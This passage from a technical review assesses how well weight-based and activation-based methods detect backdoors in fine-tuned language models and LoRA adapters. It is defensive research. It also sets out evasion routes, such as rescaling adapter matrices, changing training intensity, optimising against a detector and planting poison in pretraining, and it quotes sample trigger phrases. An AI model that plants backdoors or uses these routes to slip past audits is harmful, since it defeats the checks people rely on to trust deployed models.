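On Llama 1B, the standard deviation ordered only five of the nine clean-poisoned pairs correctly, while the mean separated the groups perfectly. Lelle suggests that poisoning raised the sizes evenly across this model, but the average change ranged from +4.1% in the gate matrices to −1.2% in the down matrices. With only three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned ones highest one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics. The mean is more credible than a statistic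 picked only after seeing these results, because it had already done well on Qwen 1.5B. However, an auditor who had calibrated on Qwen 1.5B would have chosen the standard deviation over the mean.

Despite the 7B result, some weight-only detectors do find backdoors in larger models. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on seven base models with up to 13 billion weights, and the AUC was 1.000 on each. In August 2026, Pitzalis and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.998 on the largest of these models, Llama-2-13B. Both detectors use far more information about each adapter than Lelle's single number. But in both studies the training and test adapters shared a base model and a type of attack, so these results don't show that a detector trained on one model works on another. None of this work tested models with more than 13 billion weights.

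### A threshold for one rank

The LoRA rank also changes the scores. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 1.5B at ranks 8 and 32 and applied the rank-16 threshold of 10.52 (in the same units) to them.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
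| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The threshold misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32, even though the AUC within each rank is 1.000. As with PEFTGuard on unseen attacks, a detector can have a good AUC and still misclassify adapters because its threshold is misplaced.

The same caution applies to a more encouraging result from Pitzalis and colleagues. They used adapters of nine ranks, from 8 to 2,048, and tested their detector on each rank after training it on the other eight. The AUC was at least 0.98 for every rank except 2,048, where it was 0.96. They also report high accuracy, but they set the threshold using the known number of poisoned adapters in the test set. Lelle's statistic would pass that test too, since it orders adapters correctly within each rank. The result therefore shows that the detector's ordering of adapters carries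 over to a new rank, but not that a fixed threshold would.

An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a threshold for that rank. The published formula for Lelle's statistic also leaves out the constant factor that scales $BA$ when the adapter runs. An attacker could halve every entry of $B$ and double that factor, which would halve the score without changing the model's behaviour. Including the factor in the formula would prevent this.

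### Testing behaviour instead

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It puts 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often each phrase makes the filter answer BENIGN. The score is the highest rate minus the average rate. For one adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase produced BENIGN every time and the average rate was 30%, so the score was 0.70. The threshold, taken from the same four clean adapters, was 0.025.

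With the exact trigger removed from the list, the detector still caught all 30 poisoned adapters. Five of the remaining phrases also referred to RFCs, and the model had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the whole phrase. With every RFC reference removed, the detector caught 25 of the 30. On this base model, the weight statistic caught the other five.

The behavioural detector carried over without a new threshold. The six poisoned 7B adapters tested scored from 0.38 to 0.85, and the clean one scored 0.016. On Llama 1B, three poisoned adapters scored from 0.17 to 0.60, and a clean one scored 0.012. This is probably because the score is a difference between shares of prompts, which is comparable across models, whereas the normal size of a weight update depends on the model and the training.

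Each new base model had only one clean adapter, though, so these results are weak evidence about false alarms. When Lelle tried a second trigger on Qwen 1.5B, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", a clean adapter scored 0.031, high enough to set off the alarm. The detector also depended heavily on its list of phrases. When the list left out this trigger and its close variants, the poisoned adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031 and the clean one scored 0.029, so the score could not separate them.

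Even the detector's success on Llama was partly luck. The model had learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger, rather than to "RFC", and many phrases on the list happened to begin with "per". One of the nonsense phrases meant as a control, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", starts with the same token and got 85% to 90% of injections past the filter in the two adapters with the strongest backdoors.

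### When the training method changes

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) studied a related question about training objectives rather than backdoors, using 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten "healthy" adapters learned to imitate good answers from a public dataset of human preferences. Another 14 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one.

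Ten more adapters were made without training. Using a method based on activation steering, Paul measured how the model's internal activity differed between contrasting prompts and wrote that difference directly into the LoRA matrices. The remaining four adapters came from an earlier pilot study.

The classifier used the size and shape of each update's spectrum, and how closely the update's main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. Direction had the most influence. The classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly, and it also told every pair of categories apart. But the healthy and DPO adapters differed in both training method and objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. DPO adapters trained on the original, unreversed preferences would have been a better control.

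The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter is cleaner, since they shared a training method and settings, but its test set had only five adapters. The AUCs that Paul reports for parts of the classifier, 0.50 and 0.83, match three and five correct pairs out of six, the number of pairs that three adapters of one kind and two of the other would give. With that split, scores unrelated to the objective would produce a perfect AUC one time in ten. Paul's confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 is an artefact of bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the same few results. If those results are perfectly separated, every redrawn sample is too.

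Another analysis, using all the DPO adapters, also separated the objectives along the direction in which the updates varied most. It used more of the data and found this direction without labels. However, the adapters all used the same random seed and differed mainly in how long they had trained, so they are closer to snapshots of two training runs than to 14 independent examples. The shared seed matters because Lelle's 7B results show that variation between seeds can hide a difference that is clear within one seed.

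Paul then trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steering adapters. The AUC was 0.00, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The classifier's measurements did distinguish the two groups, but it scored every steering adapter as less suspect than every healthy one. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 1.00. An auditor would only know to do that after learning that the adapter came from steering, and would otherwise trust the steering adapters more than the healthy ones.

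It is not entirely clear which groups Paul compared to calculate the AUC. The paper describes the result as steering adapters scoring lower than DPO adapters. If the AUC is for that comparison, the steering adapters might still have scored higher than healthy ones, which is the ranking an auditor needs. The steering adapters were also broken, producing incoherent text at every strength tested. Paul acknowledges that this may explain the reversal, so the reversal is weak evidence about working adapters made by other methods.

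Pitzalis and colleagues found a reversal in a more realistic setting. They trained their detector on four adapter methods and tested it on a fifth. When the fifth was ordinary LoRA or one of three close variants, the AUC was at least 0.99. When it was AdaLoRA, which changes the rank of each update during training, the AUC fell to 0.26, so the detector usually scored poisoned adapters as less suspicious than clean ones. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC on other AdaLoRA adapters was 1.00. The weights again contained the information needed to detect poisoning, but what the detector learned from other kinds of adapter did not carry over to AdaLoRA.

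Correctly identifying an adapter's training objective may not reveal whether the adapter is harmful. Paul's classifier gave drift scores close to 1 both to DPO adapters trained to prefer harmful answers and to those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the first group complied with 27%. The second complied with 15%, only slightly more than the 11% for healthy adapters.

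### What would calibration cost?

These failures make sense if a detector learns what is normal for one base model and one way of training. Lelle's statistic can be thought of roughly as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{normal level} + \text{seed variation} + \text{effect of poison}$$

On Qwen 1.5B at rank 16, poisoning raises the score by about 0.46, and changing the seed typically moves it by 0.11. But switching from rank 16 to rank 8 lowers the normal score by about 2.5, and switching to the 7B model lowers it by 4.3. Poisoning is easy to detect only when the auditor already knows the normal score and the seed variation is small.

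One response is to calibrate the detector separately for each setting. Adapter files normally state the base model and the rank, and the matrix shapes confirm the rank. Lelle recommends a threshold for each rank, and Paul suggests a classifier for each known training method, plus a general anomaly detector for unknown ones. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that calibration can work on models with 7 to 13 billion weights if the auditor has enough labelled adapters and the attack is familiar.

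Calibrating a detector for each setting would require many clean adapters. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ clean adapters, the expected false-positive rate on new ones from the same process is $1/(n+1)$. A rate of 1% takes 99 clean adapters, and a rate of 0.1% takes 999. At the 1% rate, an auditor covering ten base models, three ranks and five kinds of task would need 99 adapters for each of 150 combinations, or 14,850 in total. These clean adapters alone would slightly outnumber all the adapters in PADBench. Assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve would reduce the number needed, but the false-positive rate would then depend on the extreme end of the curve, where a small sample gives little information.

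A large repository probably has the resources to do this for its most popular base models. Accounting for the training recipe is harder, because an adapter file need not include the learning rate, the number of training steps or the training objective, and an attacker can lie about all three. The auditor would have to calibrate on a mixture of plausible recipes, which widens the range of normal scores and makes a poisoned adapter's score more likely to fall within it. An attacker can also pick a recipe the auditor has never calibrated on.

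## Can the weights show what the trigger is, or what it does?

The adapter detectors above give each adapter a single score. An auditor who sees a high score still doesn't know which phrase to test or what the model would do in response. Khilar looks for the phrase in the weights, ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. Other methods, such as trigger inversion, require running the suspect model many times.

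### How strongly does an update act on a token?

A model represents each token as a vector that passes from layer to layer. Khilar reasons that if fine-tuning has taught the model to react to "ledger", the matrices that receive the vector for "ledger" must have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The test multiplies a token's vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. For example, the earlier 2-by-2 update maps (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 1) to zero, so a token with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.5, one with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.3, and one with (0, 1) scores 0.

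Each layer has two groups of matrices that receive these vectors: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the gate and up matrices of the MLP. Khilar treats each group in each layer as a separate site. The salience of token $k$ at a site in layer $l$ is the average over the site's matrices:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M \, x_l[k] \rVert$$

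Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices at the site and $x_l[k]$ is their input vector when the token is $k$. The scan covers ten sites across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

A token enters the model as a fixed vector, its embedding, but every layer adds to that vector, so the embedding is the wrong input to use at layer 8. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the five vectors that arrive at each site. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect model with the same base. Khilar froze the embeddings in all the fine-tuning runs so that the method could not rely on looking for changed embeddings.

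### Why raw scores fail

Salience alone mostly picks the wrong tokens. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions, and any token that lies along those directions gets a high score, whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. This is why the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, which means one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's.

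The correction compares each token with its own normal score. Khilar takes several clean fine-tunes, calculates salience for the difference between every pair of them, and finds each token's mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$. The suspect's weight difference also uses a clean fine-tune as its reference, rather than the base model, so that the two calculations match. The token's standard score is

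$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Two invented tokens show the effect:

| Token | Salience in the suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "lantern" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Raw salience puts "river" far ahead, but it scores about 9 in every fine-tune. "Lantern" is the token that this particular fine-tune treats differently.

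The method gives each token its highest standard score from the ten sites, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top token that remains. It needs at least five clean models, plus a sixth as the reference. Five models give only ten pairs, and the pairs overlap, so a standard score of 5 is more likely than it would be under a bell curve. With 49,152 tokens scored at ten sites, some clean tokens will score high by chance.

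Both corrections matter. On three trigger designs, the standard score found a trigger token every time and raw salience never did. The clean models need not share the suspect model's task, since the method was right on all six designs tested with clean models from an unrelated task. Khilar also tested 12 models, most of which had some early layers held at their base values so that the trace lay deeper. The method returned an exact trigger token for ten of them using the averaged vectors and for seven using each token on its own.

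### The held-out test

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, then tested it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. A test counted as a success only if the top token was part of the trigger. The procedure succeeded on all eight SmolLM2-360M models (four phrases with two random seeds each) and on all six GPT-2-medium models (two phrases with three seeds each), which have a different architecture. It also succeeded six times out of six on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these results out of the total because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

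Succeeding in 14 out of 14 runs is a strong result, because a random guess would almost never succeed, but the runs used only six phrases. If the runs were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 19%. If runs with the same phrase tend to succeed or fail together, the result counts as only six successes, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%. The GPT-2 phrases were also used in earlier experiments that guided the choice of layers, so only the eight SmolLM2 runs test the whole procedure on new material.

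The method is less reliable when the backdoor lies deeper in the model. It recovered 12 of 14 triggers when the poisoned training left the first six layers unchanged, but only four of eight when the first 13 were unchanged. It recovered none when Khilar optimised the training against the statistic, although the backdoors still worked.

### The trigger, or just a frequent new word?

A fine-tuned model can react to a phrase because it saw the phrase often in training, even if the phrase doesn't trigger any special behaviour. Khilar's decoys are meant to rule out this explanation, but they only partly do. The model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" also trained on "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", each with honest answers and as often as the trigger. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt"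 each appear in one, so a method that simply returned the most frequent new word would also pass the test.

Earlier experiments with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" help separate these explanations. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th by raw salience relative to the base model in an ordinary clean fine-tune. It ranked 107th in a control that Khilar calls an honest twin, apparently trained on the same phrases with honest answers only, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Most of the rise in rank therefore seems to come from exposure to the word. But the backdoor itself also leaves a trace, because "protocol" still had the highest standard score in all three backdoored models when Khilar used a same-seed twin as the reference instead of the base model, which should cancel out the effect of exposure.

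A real auditor has no such twin, because making one requires the training data. The top token is best treated as a word to test, which requires running the suspect model.

### False alarms from a different learning rate

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar takes the highest standard score in the scan and flags the suspect model if it exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models kept out of the calibration. This test caught every backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

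The probable reason is that subtracting a clean reference cancels the movement shared by all fine-tunes only when both models have moved equally far. Suppose ordinary clean training moves the weights 4 units in the shared direction. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate moves only about 1 unit, so subtracting the reference leaves a difference of about 3, which looks abnormal.

Khilar's fix is to rescale every model's update at each site to the typical size of a clean update before subtracting. In the example, this turns the 1 back into a 4. With this fix, the detector caught every backdoored model in the test and flagged none of the six clean ones, though with so few clean models the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%. Rescaling might also have helped with the thresholds that failed when the LoRA rank changed, since those failures came largely from the size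 of the update. It would not correct for a training method that moves the weights in different directions.

### A trace is not the mechanism

The scan detects something that correlates with the trigger, not the backdoor's mechanism, since restoring the scanned weights left the attack success rate at 0.97. The mechanism seems to have several copies, since no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor. Khilar had to restore 7, 9 and 15 layers cumulatively to remove it in three different models. In one Qwen model, further clean training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first, so a positive result can come from a model that no longer misbehaves.

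Even so, knowing the word was enough to block most of the backdoors. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 models so that they no longer responded to the recovered token's direction, and the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14. The same edit with a random token left it at 0.65. The edit probably worked where restoring the weights failed because it stops the early layers from responding to the word at all, while restoring the weights undoes only what fine-tuning changed. Deleting the word from the user's prompt worked about as well. Across six designs, the average attack success rate was 0.05 with deletion and 0.10 with the edit, and deletion did not reduce clean accuracy.

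These results come from a single author and cover one synthetic task and one payload. The largest model has half a billion weights. The trigger is in 12.5% of the training examples, whereas 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, were enough in the security-filter experiments described earlier. Khilar used full fine-tunes, so it is unclear whether the method works on LoRA adapters. An early run on a 1.5-billion-weight model ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, but it used raw salience, which also fails on some smaller models.

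The trigger phrases were all of a similar kind, such as "Pelican dossier:" and "Vellum charter:". The final filter would discard a trigger made only of digits or very short words. Khilar accepts that someone who constructs the weights directly, instead of fine-tuning on poisoned data, can plant backdoors that no efficient method could find.

### What about the payload?

Khilar's scan reads the input side of the update and gives no information about the payload. The output side may contain some. Khilar reports that, in the work on the 20-feature adapter detector, poisoning moved the payload's token from rank 21 to rank 4.75 on the output side of attention. This suggests that a shortlist of top-ranked tokens could include the payload when it is a fixed word. The list would be less helpful for a payload such as agreeing with the user, which has no single token.

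A more ambitious approach is to describe the update in ordinary language, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to do in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Khilar reports that their method, which has to run the network, recovered none of 100 triggers. Running the model does help when the fine-tuning is narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training strongly biases a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, and that simple tools can use these to reveal the subject of the training. But a subject is much easier to recover than a trigger, because a backdoor's effects appear mainly on inputs that contain the trigger.

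### Watching the strongest directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid having to guess the trigger by waiting for someone to use it. They take the strongest directions of the weight difference and monitor how closely the running model's activations line up with them. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple parts:

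$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, not a salience. The vector $v_i$ determines which inputs a part responds to, and $u_i$ is the direction in which it pushes the output. The 2-by-2 update has one part, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The monitor uses the 20 strongest output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from its MLP down matrix. For each token, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activation $a$ and each direction $u$:

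$$\cos(a, u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor records the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary use. If the range so far is −0.15 to 0.20 and a new prompt produces 0.45, the monitor flags that prompt.

Like the spectral detectors, the monitor relies on a backdoor leaving a strong direction in the update. Zhong and Raghunathan show that gradient descent on a single fixed input gives an update with exactly one nonzero singular value. But the monitor's requirement is much weaker than the spectral detectors', because the backdoor only has to be among the 20 strongest directions of some matrix. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A statistic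 based on the largest singular value could easily miss such a backdoor.

The method also has a simple limit on false alarms. If $n$ ordinary prompts come from the same source, the newest one has a chance of $1/n$ of giving the highest value for a direction and $1/n$ of giving the lowest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions. To guarantee a false alarm rate below 1%, the auditor would need 232,000 prompts. In practice, about 45,000 were enough, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same prompts. The guarantee assumes that ordinary use stays the same, so the false alarm rate can rise above the limit if users take up a new topic.

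### How often did the monitor catch the trigger?

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models of about 7 billion weights with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic or the ability to produce certain content. For the unlearned models, a flag is correct if the prompt is about the removed material. The false-positive rates below are for ordinary conversations.

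| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of several trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tune, one word or a pair of words | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tune, either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
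| Unlearning, Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning, hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning, harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine backdoor set-ups, but its table includes a figure of 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. This can only be part of the explanation, because when they repeated the training with rare words, the share of triggered prompts flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, although the share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%. They note that the new model was somewhat incoherent.

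The full fine-tunes are an easy test because at least half of the 1,252 training examples in each contained trigger words, so a large part of the update concerned the trigger. The quality of the training data also mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and Raghunathan used a different dataset that left the models incoherent, and the monitor flagged only 56% of completed answers for the backdoor that needed a pair of words. With the new data, it flagged 100%.

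The models from poisoned reinforcement learning are better evidence. Another team made them, and the update is measured from the original Llama 2 base model, so it includes everything they learned from later training. The monitor still flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of the five models.

As with Khilar's scan, an alarm does not show that the backdoor works. In the fully fine-tuned models with a one-word trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt by step 100 of training, but the models acquired their backdoors only at around step 250. The monitor was responding to something the models had learned about the trigger before they reliably produced the payload.

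An alarm gives the auditor the prompt, which contains the trigger, and the model's answer, which may show the payload. The auditor learns more from these than from Khilar's single token, but only once someone has used the backdoor. The monitor also widens its ranges after each alarm, so it may not flag the same trigger again.

The unlearning experiments test more directly whether the directions help produce a behaviour. When a prompt set off an alarm, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged direction from the activations. With the alarm made more sensitive, this restored 77% of the score that the model with 34% detection had lost on hazardous biology questions, so those directions helped suppress the answers. On the Harry Potter model, the monitor detected the topic much better, but removing the directions did not restore the facts. The model named the series again but attributed it to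 R. L. Stine.

### Searching a public model for unknown behaviour

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for behaviours that nobody had described in advance. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected those with the most extreme values for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words.

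The summaries led to some correct predictions. For Qwen, 26 mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method identified the heaviest user, but the counts did not predict the large difference between OLMo and Llama. Three of OLMo's summaries mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, though such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the samples that Zhong and Raghunathan checked from its fine-tuning data.

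It missed material that was much more common. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may have done little to change the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but it means an auditor who finds no direction for a subject cannot conclude that the subject was absent from training.

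The limitation is more basic for backdoors, because the search can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations it uses. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the first version of their work in *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, where they say they could neither prove nor rule out backdoors in the public models, since the conversations might not have contained the triggers.

An auditor searching a million conversations might miss a trigger even if it appeared among them. For one Llama direction, the most extreme conversation was about Chinese politics, but most of the ten most extreme were about programming or language, and the short summary did not mention politics. The summary would probably also leave out a trigger that appeared in just one conversation. The auditor would have to read the extreme conversations individually, and with 40 directions per layer there are thousands of them.

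The search is also less reliable without a base model whose weights can be subtracted. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the suspect model's weights alone, the monitor caught every use of the backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

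## Would the traces remain if the poison were part of ordinary training?

Most of the test backdoors described so far are easier to find because they come from a short fine-tune of a known base model on a narrow task. The auditor can subtract the base model's exact weights, and the difference contains little besides the backdoor and one simple skill. The training sets are also small and heavily poisoned. Khilar uses about 2,000 questions on 171 capitals, and an eighth of the questions contain the trigger. The share of poisoned examples is even higher in the full fine-tunes by Zhong and Raghunathan.

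Someone who uploads a poisoned adapter may well work this way. But a model can also pick up poison from web text during pretraining, its first and longest round of training, or from a few hundred bad examples in a large instruction dataset. A rough formula shows what changes:

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta W_{\text{clean}} + \Delta W_{\text{poison}} + E$$

Here $E$ is the error from subtracting an imperfect reference. In most tests so far, $E$ is zero or close to it, and the clean part is small. More realistic training makes $E$ or the clean part larger, or removes the poison part. The formula is approximate because poisoned examples also affect what a model learns from clean ones.

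### How hard the model trained on the poison

Even in a short fine-tune, the attacker decides how intensively the model trains on the poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects detection. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small model, trained either to judge film reviews or to spot hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the backdoored models at three levels of intensity.

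| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | Stopping point | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | 70% attack success | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | 70% attack success | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% throughout.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, which searches for a phrase that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label. The third is a meta-classifier, which classifies other models as clean or poisoned using five simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. It learns from 100 example models, half of them poisoned. On 140 models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detected 69% each.

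Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. These counts may understate the effect, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

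Aggressive and conservative training defeat detectors for different reasons. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works and similar phrases do almost nothing, so a search that follows the slope of the loss has no guidance until it is very close to the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further than they moved in the models the meta-classifier learned from. After conservative training, the search can reach the trigger but may not identify it, because the loss there is still high, at about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

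The loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the attack success rates. With two possible labels, every input on which the trigger works has a loss below 0.69. If the trigger works on 70% of inputs, the rest would need an average loss of at least 15. At a loss of 15, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of about one in three million. The plotted loss may be on a different scale.

The main experiment also measured detection only on backdoored models, so it gives no false-positive rates for these tasks. The fall from 100% to 0% may therefore be partly a threshold problem, as with the adapter detectors on unfamiliar attacks. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the meta-classifier's training set.

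They did not test methods based on the weight difference, where lighter training should shrink the part due to the poison. The other studies provide a little evidence on this. In one full fine-tune by Zhong and Raghunathan, with several alternative trigger words, the monitor flagged 85% of triggered prompts after 100 training steps and 100% after 300, but the backdoor had not fully formed at 100 steps. Khilar's scan found the trigger in both models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and in both trained at twice the usual rate. It therefore seems less sensitive to the learning rate than the meta-classifier, although this comparison rests on only four models and the poisoned share was always 12.5%.

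### A long and varied fine-tune

An attacker does not need to keep the poisoned share of the training data high. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate hardly changed.

This suggests that the poison part of the update stays about the same size while the clean part grows. With a hundred times as many clean examples, the clean part could grow tenfold to a hundredfold, depending on how much the examples' effects on the weights cancel out. Measures of size and concentration would probably fail first, since the strongest directions would come from clean training. Khilar's scan would still work in principle, but the clean models used for calibration would need similarly long and varied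 training. The monitor would work only if the backdoor was still among the 20 strongest directions in at least one matrix.

The public models that Zhong and Raghunathan searched had this kind of training. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% of the fine-tuning data they sampled for OLMo, but only 1.5% of the summaries of OLMo's directions mentioned mathematics. Like the earlier results for politics and Midjourney prompts, this suggests that a subject's share of the training data is a poor predictor of whether it gets its own direction, so a rare backdoor might or might not get one.

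Minder and colleagues tested dilution directly, though in activations rather than weights. They studied 33 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted this average into the tokens it most resembled, and added it to the model's activations to see how the model's writing changed. For the baking model, the tokens included "Culinary", and when the average was added, the model answered a request for a joke with text about cake baking.

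An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it managed only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The team attributes the trace to overfitting. Every training example shared a subject, so a constant bias towards that subject could lower the model's loss. When the team removed this bias from three models, their loss on the fine-tuning text rose. For two of them, the loss on ordinary text fell, which suggests that the bias had been worsening their performance on it.

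If the trace comes from a shared subject, adding unrelated text should weaken it. When the team mixed 4,000 ordinary web documents into 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the trace weakened considerably. With 40,000 ordinary documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace soonest but also learned the facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

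These results give reason to doubt that methods that succeed on narrow test models will also work on ordinary ones. But they don't fully apply to backdoors, because a trigger appears in only some of the examples, so a model gains nothing by making the payload more likely on every input. Khilar's scan looks for an unusual response to one token, and a model may need that response however much ordinary data is mixed in with the poison. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and repeat the scan as more ordinary data is added.

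### Poison in pretraining

The poisoned share is smallest in pretraining. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models for their pretraining experiments. In the largest, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, though they contained only about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200. An increase of 50 is enough to produce noticeable gibberish.

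For methods that use a weight difference, dilution is not the main problem here. Suppose that pretraining gives a model the weights $W_0 + P$, where $P$ is the effect of the poison, and that somebody then fine-tunes it on clean data, adding $F$. Subtracting the public base model gives

$$(W_0 + P + F) - (W_0 + P) = F$$

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights cancels out poison that both models contain. An adapter detector would correctly classify the adapter as clean, although the model that runs with it has a backdoor. Khilar's scan and the monitor would also miss the backdoor, because both start from this difference in weights. None of these methods would report an error, so the auditor might not realise that the result covers only the fine-tune.

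If the suspect model is the base model, there is no earlier trusted model to subtract, so the weight difference is undefined. An auditor could try subtracting an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Some developers publish these, including the makers of the open Pythia models. But the difference between the final model and a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining includes the effect of half of all the training data. If the poison was scattered throughout the data, it also affected the checkpoint, so subtraction removes part of its signal.

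A clean model of the same design, trained separately, is no better as a reference, because the same behaviour can be stored in differently arranged weights. Suppose the reference has the matrix on the right, and the suspect has the same two rows in the opposite order:

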